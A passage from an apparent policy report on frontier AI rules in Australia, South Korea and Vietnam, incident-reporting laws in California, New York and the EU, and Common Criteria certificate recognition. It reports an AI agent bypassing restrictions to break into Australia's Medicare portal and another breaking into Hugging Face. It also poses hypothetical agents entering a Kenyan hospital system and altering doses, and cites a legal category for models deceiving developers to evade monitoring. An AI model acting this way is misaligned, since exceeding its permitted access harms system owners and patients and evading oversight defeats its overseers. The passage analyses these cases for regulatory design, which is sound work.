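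The United States has meanwhile made it riskier for other countries to follow Europe. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and regulations that burden American technology companies. In August he threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules.

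This pressure may have encouraged the EU to delay parts of the Act, but it was not the only cause. Dozens of European companies had asked for a pause in July 2025, and the missing standards were a real problem. The AI Office later questioned the leading American developers, so the EU has not abandoned enforcement.

Smaller economies are less able to resist American pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In a trade agreement that October, Malaysia promised to consult Washington before making a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement would endanger essential American interests. Governments in a similar position have to consider that they might lose American trade or chips if they copy the AI Act, and the EU offers them no easier access to anything in return.

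## Australia and South Korea: frontier AI rules in countries that do not lead development

Australia has no frontier developer, but in November 2026 its government announced safety duties for every company that builds frontier models and operates there. South Korea, whose developers trail the American and Chinese leaders, has had a law with similar aims in force since January.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

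On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The agent, which was running on an unreleased prototype model, bypassed restrictions and reached a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it sent a message to a general email inbox that officials checked once a day. OpenAI has since apologised for the breach and its slow response. It is still unclear whether the break-in violated any Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, considered the damage minor but called the intrusion and the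 delay "completely unacceptable", as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

No Australian hospital or ministry had bought this model. A country can evidently be harmed by a frontier model it does not import, and conditions on what its own institutions buy would not have prevented this break-in.

### Plans that came before the disclosure

The government had decided to legislate on AI before it knew about the breach. It proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024 but favoured light-touch regulation by 2025, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. Then, on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legislated "Australian Standards for AI" and set up an Office of AI in his own department to draft them. In his press release, *AI in Australia's interests*, he said no other government had yet legislated such a framework for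 large data centres and AI training.

The July plan was mostly about data centres and copyright. Albanese wanted technology companies to cover the cost of the power they use and to pay Australian writers and musicians for training AI on their work. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that he also warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security" to foreign monopolies. He still wanted technology companies to come to Australia, and one of the new office's tasks is to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to *Office of AI*, a page from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C).

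In August the prime minister and the state and territory leaders endorsed the plan, including some conditions on AI training. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, could not tell what those conditions would be. The department's consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), followed in September and argues that Australia cannot forgo investment in data centres but must not let them raise household energy bills or threaten scarce water. The public could comment from 18 September to 9 October, according to PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026).

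The proposed data-centre rules start at 30 megawatts (MW) of capacity. As Mills (2026) explains in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, operators of sites between 30 and 100 MW would face basic energy and water requirements. Operators with a site above 100 MW, or a portfolio of 150 MW, would also have duties to local communities and workers.

To meet the energy requirement, an operator would have to underwrite enough new renewable generation to offset all the power it uses, backed by batteries, pumped hydro or gas. It would also have to pay for its grid connection and use less power when the grid is under strain, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

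A megawatt limit is a poor substitute for a compute threshold because it is based on electricity use. Suppose each AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 1.4 kilowatts and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A 30 MW site could then run about 21,000 chips and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly two weeks. But a site of the same size that streams films or processes bank payments would face the same energy and water rules, even though it trains no AI models.

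Safety was a smaller part of the September proposal. Companies training advanced models in Australia would have to meet minimum security standards and tell the authorities about "reportable AI incidents". This duty depended on where a company trained its models, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, but it presumably trained the prototype elsewhere.

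### Six duties and a planned regulator

The government commissioned a rapid review of the breach in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the review recommended that the government consider requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, which conflicts with the developer's intentions. It also suggested criminal penalties for the worst violations. The government accepted all 18 recommendations.

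On the same day Albanese announced six duties, which So (2026) lists in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*. A frontier company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from its models;
3. notify the government rapidly of significant incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of its models;
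5. publish and maintain a safety and security framework;
6. update its practices as the technology and the standards change.

These duties would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, wherever it trains its models. The change in scope since September is the clearest sign of the breach's influence.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose "significant" penalties, although the government has not said how large they would be. The regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute, which can currently only advise. The government expects to legislate in early 2027, and there was no bill text when Mills (2026) wrote *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*.

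The government describes frontier AI loosely, as the most advanced models at a given time, according to The New Indian Express. This definition uses neither the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP nor California's of 10²⁶, and a developer could not tell from it whether the law covers a particular model. The duties overlap more with existing rules, since a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice already writes a safety framework, assesses risks and reports serious incidents.

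The six duties do not let a company comply with European or Californian law instead. The bill could still add a clause allowing this, since the Office of AI is to consult trading partners as well as industry when it designs the standards, according to the law firm Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*.

Domestic harm explains the November duties better than any of the usual routes of diffusion. A bill about power, water and copyright was already under way, and the breach gave ministers a reason to extend it to the conduct of foreign laboratories. Emulation may have shaped the list of duties. Albanese had also signed a joint call for stronger safeguards with other leaders in September, as Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) reported. But he presents Australia as a first mover, which a government seeking credit for following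 a respected model would be unlikely to do.

Trade pressure, if it had any effect, discouraged strict rules. Australia competes with other countries for data centres, and Albanese has said that it could lose the investment altogether if it tries to legislate for every risk. Ministers also did not mention any reward from abroad for strict rules, such as better access to models.

Australia has modest leverage over developers because a company could leave its market of fewer than 30 million people much more easily than the EU's. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier supply chain by attracting "training compute". A developer with an expensive data centre outside Sydney would have more to lose by ignoring the regulator, but the government would also risk losing that investment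 if it drove the developer away.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres and small companies. It also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to label realistic fakes. Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Article 32 adds safety duties for the largest models.

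Those duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training computation, ten times the EU's threshold. The government set this threshold in the act's enforcement decree and added criteria about how advanced and how risky a model is. When the act took effect, the science ministry knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met them all.

A developer that does meet them must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the ministry. Article 32 does not require independent evaluation or set a deadline for reporting an individual incident. If an AI agent broke into a Korean ministry's website, Article 32 alone might not ensure that the South Korean government learned of it any sooner than the Australian government did.

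A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), at least 10 billion won of revenue from AI services, or an average of at least one million daily users in the country. The representative submits the company's safety results, much as an authorised representative in the EU holds documents for the AI Office.

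The maximum fine in South Korea is only 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas in Europe a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. A developer that neglects its safety duties under the Korean law can be fined only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem. The Korean ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone, during which it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

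South Korea is an awkward example of an importing country. LG, SK Telecom, Naver and Upstage all build large language models, and the government gives selected developers access to computing power. But these models are much smaller than the frontier ones. SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the company unveiled at the end of 2025, uses about 33 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from around 10 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

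C ≈ 6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or one-fiftieth of the Korean threshold. (In a model of this type, only the parameters that are active for a given token count towards the computation.) Newer Korean models may be larger, but for now Article 32 is in practice a rule for foreigners. In that respect South Korea resembles Australia. Its ambitions are different, because it wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers and its factories already make much of the memory that AI chips need.

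The act's text fits emulation well, though Korean officials borrowed from more than one source. Its high-impact AI category resembles the EU's high-risk category, and both laws require foreign companies to appoint representatives. The 10²⁶ figure appeared earlier in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. This mixture is closer to Crum's prediction that regulators would borrow from one another in several directions than to a simple Brussels effect.

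South Korea had other motives too. Korean lawmakers had been proposing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. A wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 strengthened the case for labelling, but it had little to do with frontier models. Competition with other countries for AI investment probably explains the high threshold and low fines. The EU offered no reward for the act, and South Korea had held its adequacy decision on personal data since 2021.

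### Vietnam's law without frontier duties

Vietnam, a lower-middle-income country, passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three levels of risk. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, and their foreign suppliers need a contact point in the country or, for some systems, an authorised representative. Companies must also notify the authorities of serious incidents.

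The law sets no compute threshold and no separate duties for frontier models. Earlier drafts included the European category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the National Assembly passed a shorter text without it. The incident rule might still apply if a frontier model caused serious harm inside a Vietnamese hospital's software. It less clearly covers a developer whose unreleased model attacked a Vietnamese website from abroad.

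Vietnamese drafters most likely copied the risk categories from European law, since they had already used European wording in their privacy law. They dropped the frontier chapter, which suggests that governments copy only what they expect to use. Vietnam has no frontier developer to supervise and few specialists who could understand a safety report from one.

Malaysia, which is richer, may be next. Its National AI Office took comments on an AI governance bill for three weeks in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Office closes consultation on AI Governance Bill*. The bill has to be consistent with Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, which gives Malaysia a reason to be cautious about regulating American developers.

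### Free-riding on other countries' rules

A small country such as Kenya could reasonably decide to write no frontier rules, since it already benefits from the fixes that developers make for the AI Office. If it passed its own law, it would have to pay for a regulator, compete with the laboratories for staff, and risk American tariffs or a delayed launch. If it waits until the end of 2027, it should also be able to read Australia's bill and see what South Korea does after its grace period.

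Whether a country should pass its own frontier AI law depends partly on how much harm foreign rules already prevent there. Suppose, as an invented example, that unregulated frontier models would cause $100 million of harm a year in a country, and that good rules could prevent $20 million of it. If foreign rules already prevent 90% of that $20 million, a national law can prevent at most another $2 million a year, which does not justify a regulator that costs $10 million a year. If foreign rules prevent only 30%, a national law could prevent up to another $14 million a year and might be worth its cost.

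That share probably differs by duty, and it should be high for evaluation. If a European tester finds that a model helps novices make pathogens and the developer fixes it, a second test in Nairobi adds little, except perhaps if it is done in Swahili. Compute thresholds offer even less to a country where nobody trains frontier models.

Incident reporting is different, because the value of a report depends on who receives it. A developer that reports a break-in to the EU's AI Office has met its European duty even if nobody tells the victim in Canberra. OpenAI did not tell Australia for almost three months, and during that time officials could not check what the agent had taken or whether it had left a way back in. A country that relies on foreign rules also has no say if they are revoked, as Biden's reporting requirements were in January 2025.

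An importing country could fill these gaps without copying the whole AI Act. It could pass a short law requiring developers to notify a named office within, say, 72 hours of discovering that their model has entered a computer system in the country or harmed someone there, and rely on foreign tests for the rest. Such a law would not have stopped the Medicare breach, and the government might struggle to enforce it against a developer with no local office or data centre. But it would cost little to run, and developers hoping to sell to the country's banks and ministries would have a reason to comply.

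## California's equivalence clause, and one incident reported to several regulators

A developer whose AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems may have to report the same event to several governments, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline. The equivalence clause in California's frontier AI law partly remedies this duplication. An importing country could adapt it to learn about break-ins on its own territory without building a whole reporting system.

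### California's incident rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its incident rules cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The state can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the law lists four kinds:

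- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

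A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An agent that copies a hospital's patient records but injures nobody would therefore rarely cause a reportable incident.

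The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force with jurisdiction, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and loss of control counts only once it has killed or injured someone. If an agent is changing drug doses but has not yet harmed a patient, the developer could argue that the 24 hours have not started.

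### The equivalence clause step by step

The drafters designed SB 53's incident rules to accommodate later federal requirements, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. The clause works as follows:

1. The Office of Emergency Services examines a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those required by this section", and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
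2. If the document passes, the office may designate it by regulation.
3. A developer that wants to use the designated rule declares this to the office.
4. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident rules, as far as it meets the federal standard. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates California law.
5. The developer can withdraw its declaration. If the federal rule no longer passes the test, the office must revoke the designation.

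The wording resembles the European Union's "essentially equivalent" test for privacy, but California officials have a much easier job because they compare one reporting rule with another. The European Commission has to study a country's courts, regulators and intelligence agencies.

A federal rule can qualify under this clause even if it doesn't require developers to report to the state, so California's Office of Emergency Services might stop hearing about incidents there. The clause covers only federal rules, so a developer that has sent a detailed report to the EU's AI Office still has to file one in California.

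The office appears not to have designated anything by early December 2026, and it had very little to choose from.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so it might not cover an unreleased prototype that runs only in a Californian data centre.

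The amendments moved the act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final act drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts but keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

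Those 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company could therefore gain time by investigating slowly. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, that office can also approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. California and New York therefore both have a way to recognise a federal rule.

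### The federal rules on offer

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report AI safety incidents. The closest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers attacks on organisations such as power companies and hospitals. It would probably fail California's test because it puts the duty to report on the victim and does not aim at catastrophic risk from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) observed that the Act still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed.

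Guidance can qualify under both state laws, so a federal document does not have to be binding. However, the White House has kept its main document secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that leading developers accepted this voluntary framework, which lets the government review frontier models, in August 2026. A month later, a group of advocates asked President Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). California could hardly base a public regulation on a confidential text, and a framework for reviewing models may not include a standard for reporting incidents anyway.

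At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, its four points concern internal controls and independent audits. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, and a board committee is to review progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Duball mentions no promise to report incidents to anyone, so the commitment gives California no reporting standard to recognise.

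A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would supply one. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe it happened. If lives were at immediate risk, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill omits California's injury requirement, so any loss of control or theft of model weights would count.

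These standards are stricter than California's and should easily pass its test. But the bill would make the equivalence clause almost pointless because it would also pre-empt, or displace, state law. Section 9 would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the section targets. A developer that wants a single set of rules has more reason to lobby for pre-emption than for recognition.

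### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal attempt to do so since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

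A House proposal from June 2026 would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July with five original cosponsors and bipartisan support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

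The midterm elections have made federal legislation somewhat more likely. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for AI regulation among the new members but notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. State laws will therefore probably remain the only binding American incident rules for frontier models through most of 2027.

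### California, New York and the EU compared

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice follow a third timetable, with deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Four kinds, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Close to California's definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
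| Start of the deadline | Discovery of the incident | Determination that an incident occurred | Awareness that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
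| Outside rules it can accept | Federal only | Federal only | None |

New York has the shortest general deadline, but the EU's code covers many more events. A recognition test that compared only the deadlines would rank New York above the EU, even though a developer would have to report a theft of patient records to the EU but not to New York.

### The OECD's common form

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It is a voluntary template with 29 items in eight groups. It does not set deadlines or name a regulator. The table below shows the template filled in for an invented case in which an American developer's agent enters the records system of a Nairobi hospital.

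| Group | What it covers | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description, date, country, the AI system, the organisations involved and the person reporting | Agent entered a records system in Kenya on day 0; the developer is reporting |
| Harm details | Type, severity and amount of harm | Loss of privacy for 40,000 patients; no known injuries |
| People and planet | The people affected, and effects on rights or the environment | Patients and hospital staff; right to privacy |
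| Economic context | Industry, business function and any critical infrastructure | Health care; patient records |
| Data and input | Any connection with training data or inputs | A web page the agent read may have misled it |
| AI model | Any connection with the model itself | The same model runs in other products |
| Task and output | The system's task and its degree of autonomy | Software testing, with no human approving each step |
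| Other information | Anything else that helps to explain the incident | The developer has stopped the agent and kept its logs |

California's form is much shorter. It requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. New York's has the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither has a separate field for the country or the victim, so a report to California could leave out which hospital was involved.

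A shared form would let a developer send the same report to several governments, but each law would still define for itself which events the developer has to report.

### Ten days before anyone notices

Suppose the agent entered the Nairobi hospital's system without being told to, and the developer learns of this on day 10. The developer has annual revenue above $500 million, sells the model in New York and Europe, and has signed the EU's code. The RAISE Act is in force. The developer's duties depend heavily on whether the agent only copied records or also changed a patient's treatment.

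| Rule | Agent copies records; no injuries | Agent changes doses; one patient injured, others at risk |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report, unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk | An appropriate authority by day 11; Office of Emergency Services by day 25 |
| New York | Probably no report | Department of Financial Services by day 13 |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office by day 15 | AI Office by day 15, or day 12 if the hospital suffered serious and irreversible disruption |
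| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it | Commerce Department by day 13 | Law enforcement by day 11; Commerce Department by day 13 |

These dates assume that the developer understands on day 10 what happened. If its lawyers take two weeks to determine that the injury was a critical safety incident, the New York report is due on day 27. The European dates are also uncertain, because the developer could argue that harm confined to Kenya does not concern the EU.

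None of the four rules clearly requires anyone to tell Kenya. California's 24-hour rule comes closest, since SB 53 does not require the appropriate authority to be American, and the Kenyan police plainly have jurisdiction over a crime in Nairobi. But the developer could call the FBI and argue that this satisfied the rule. The rule also wouldn't apply if the agent had only copied records.

Kenya's own privacy law gives the hospital 72 hours to report a data breach to the national data commissioner after learning of it, but the hospital does not know about this breach. The developer may also have duties under that law if it now holds the copied records, but Kenya would struggle to enforce them against a company without a Kenyan office. Kenya might therefore hear nothing for months, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

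### Adding a duty to forward the report

Kenya could adapt California's clause by requiring developers to send it a copy of certain incident reports. Its law would treat a developer as complying if the developer followed a designated foreign reporting rule and, whenever an incident affected a person or computer system in Kenya, sent a copy of the report to a named Kenyan office within 72 hours of discovering the incident. The developer would not have to prepare a separate Kenyan report, and the Kenyan office would learn whom to contact, such as an affected hospital.

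If Kenya designated the EU's code, its office would learn of the copied records by day 13, possibly two days before the AI Office did. If it designated SB 53, it would probably not hear about them, because SB 53 would rarely require a report about copied records if nobody was hurt, so the developer would usually have no report to send Kenya. Kenya would therefore have to examine the foreign definition of a reportable incident closely, or use its own definition and accept only the foreign form. The second option is safer for break-ins, because unauthorised entry into a Kenyan computer is a simple test that a developer can apply within hours.

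Regulators could also forward reports across borders, but California would have to change its law first. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. The EU's AI Act does let the Commission arrange to share confidential information with regulators abroad. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. Congress could extend that option to foreign governments that agreed to protect the information. International channels, such as the alert system in the 2026 Paris Declaration, might also carry warnings.

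A developer can forward a report faster than a regulator can, but it has more reason to delay. Using both routes could help catch delays. If the AI Office told Kenya's regulator only that it had received a report about a Kenyan hospital, the regulator would know to expect a copy from the developer and could ask for it.

This arrangement would make a Kenyan incident law less burdensome but would not reward Kenya for passing one. Kenya would have to pass it because it wanted to know about break-ins. The Australian case suggests that this motive can be strong after a government has suffered a break-in itself. Recognition would mainly weaken the objection that another national law means another set of paperwork for developers.

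### Confidentiality, liability and over-reporting

An incident report that explains how the developer's agent entered the hospital could help attackers if the weakness is still there. Each additional government that receives a copy increases the risk of a leak. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing them on.

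Kenya does not need the technical details on day 13, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the first notice from the victim. A notice shortened for secrecy could still identify the hospital, the dates, the data involved and a person to call at the company. The developer could give the hospital's technicians the details they need to close the gap, and send the full report to officials later under a confidentiality agreement.

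Companies also worry, realistically, that a report will become evidence against them. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco, which alleges that its agent's break-in at Hugging Face violated California's computer fraud law. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A lawyer who expects a lawsuit may advise a client to investigate for longer before determining that anything reportable happened, which would delay New York's reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard leaves less room for such delay.

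A law could keep incident reports out of evidence while still letting plaintiffs prove the same facts from other records, as the US cyber-reporting law of 2022 does. Kenya could copy that rule, but it could not stop an American court from admitting a report filed in Kenya, so developers would still have some reason to write cautiously.

The main argument for California's narrow definition is that a broader one would produce too many reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers worldwide log 10,000 attempts a year by agents to do something outside their instructions. If every attempt had to be reported to every participating government, three staff in a Nairobi office would have to read about 40 reports each working day and would soon stop reading carefully. If one attempt in 200 gets into an outside computer, counting only those break-ins leaves 50 reports, and perhaps one of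 them involves Kenya. Limiting reports to incidents that involve Kenya removes nearly all of those 50, so Kenya can use a much broader definition than California's for incidents on its own territory without overwhelming its staff.

Some incidents, however, matter to every country. If someone steals a model's weights, every country has reason to prepare for attacks that use them, so developers could report the theft to all participating governments. Such thefts should be rare enough that even a small office could read each report carefully.

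## Common Criteria: accepting another country's security certificates

A ministry that buys a firewall usually cannot practically check how secure it is. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), it can rely on a certificate that another government issued after a laboratory examined the product. The arrangement began in the late 1990s and is named after the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Like Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, it covers only conformity assessment, so members accept certificates without changing their laws.

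### How a product gets its certificate

Suppose a company makes a firewall and wants to sell it to ministries in several countries.

1. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories agree on a protection profile. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* defines this as a document that sets security requirements for a class of products, such as network firewalls.
2. The company writes a "security target", which explains how its own firewall meets those requirements and which parts the laboratory should examine.
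3. The company hires a laboratory licensed by a national certification body. The laboratory sets up the firewall from the company's manual, runs the tests and tries to exploit known weaknesses.
4. The certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.
5. Other members accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

A company can choose which country certifies its product. Spain certified Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 database in May 2024, and the Netherlands certified a database from China's Huawei in 2022, according to the CCRA's *Certified Products*. China does not belong to the arrangement, so recognition depends on where a product was certified, not where its maker is based. An AI scheme built this way could cover a developer whose home government refused to take part.

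A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. If a firewall leaves passwords to the customer's own login system, for example, the laboratory may never test how the firewall handles them. Patel (2026), who used to evaluate products at an accredited American laboratory, describes this in *SoK* as one way to leave an evaluation with little substance.

Companies put up with the process because important customers demand it. The United States, for instance, requires certification against its own protection profiles for products used in national security systems. Under the arrangement, a company doesn't have to repeat an evaluation for each of these customers.

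### Countries that issue and countries that only accept

The CCRA had 36 members in September 2026, with a signing ceremony for new ones scheduled for the 29th, according to ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*. Eighteen members issue certificates, among them the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Malaysia and Qatar. The other eighteen only accept them. They include Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Jordan, Indonesia and Ukraine, which joined without having to run a certification body.

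For these countries, the arrangement works like unilateral reliance. Ethiopia accepts German certificates but issues none for Germany to accept. Accept-only members can still take part in the arrangement's work. Ukrainian specialists attended meetings of its development board and executive subcommittee in Tokyo in April 2026, according to ICTIP (2026), the Ukrainian research institute that sent them. Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) reports that India, which issues certificates, chairs the board until April 2028.

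Some countries with plenty of specialists have also decided that issuing certificates is not worth the effort. The United Kingdom stopped in 2019 because few British customers or developers wanted certification and its cybersecurity agency thought evaluating individual products mattered less than before. New Zealand gave up its issuing status in 2021. Both still accept them, according to CCRA's *News and Events*.

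Other governments want their own certification body partly to support local industry. When Singapore became a certificate issuer in 2019, Computer Weekly's *Singapore can now certify security products based on Common Criteria* suggested that the change could strengthen the country's security industry. A Singaporean company can now get an internationally accepted certificate without hiring a laboratory abroad.

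### How members audit one another

A country that wants to issue certificates has to show other members that its certification body is competent. Under a procedure adopted by the CCRA (2004), a team from other members carries out a "shadow certification". The team first reads the candidate's rules and procedures. It then visits for two weeks, reviews at least two of the candidate's evaluations and may interview the people who certified them. Existing issuers face similar checks from their peers, normally about every five years.

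Poland joined as an accept-only member in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023, just over four years later. A country starting from nothing could easily need longer, because it has to find both laboratories and officials who can judge their work.

The auditors look at real evaluations, which is a stronger check than reading a statute. But two evaluations are a small sample, and the candidate knows they are coming. The auditors also come from governments that will later be audited, which may make them reluctant to fail anyone.

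### Why members accept less automatically since 2014

The Common Criteria grade evaluations by Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the laboratory examines the product in more depth, for example by looking at its internal design. Before the arrangement's 2014 revision, members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, as the testing company atsec (2012) explained.

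An EAL does not fix the security requirements or every test, so two laboratories could check rather different things when evaluating similar firewalls at EAL4. atsec's opinion piece *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) complained that the arrangement's managers had failed to set a common and sufficiently high standard. It said some countries had apparently stopped trusting others' certificates at the agreed levels.

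In September 2012 the management committee proposed a remedy, the collaborative protection profile. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories write these profiles together, along with the tests for each requirement. All members agreed that the profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two countries objected to the other part of the plan, which limited automatic acceptance of all other certificates to EAL2, according to the CCRA.

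The limit went into the 2014 revision anyway. Members now automatically accept an evaluation up to EAL4 if it follows a collaborative profile, and otherwise only up to EAL2. For example, the Dutch company Fox-IT makes a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The Netherlands certified it at EAL7 with additions in September 2023, but the CCRA lists no collaborative profile for it. Other members therefore have to accept the certificate only up to EAL2.

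European governments accepted one another's certificates at higher levels under a separate agreement, SOG-IS. The EU has since built its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on that agreement, according to the European Commission regulation that created it. EUCC certificates could first be issued in February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that national schemes in the EU could no longer issue new certificates from March 2026. Patel thinks the European, American and other methods could still either converge or split into regional systems.

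### Cost, delay and flawed products

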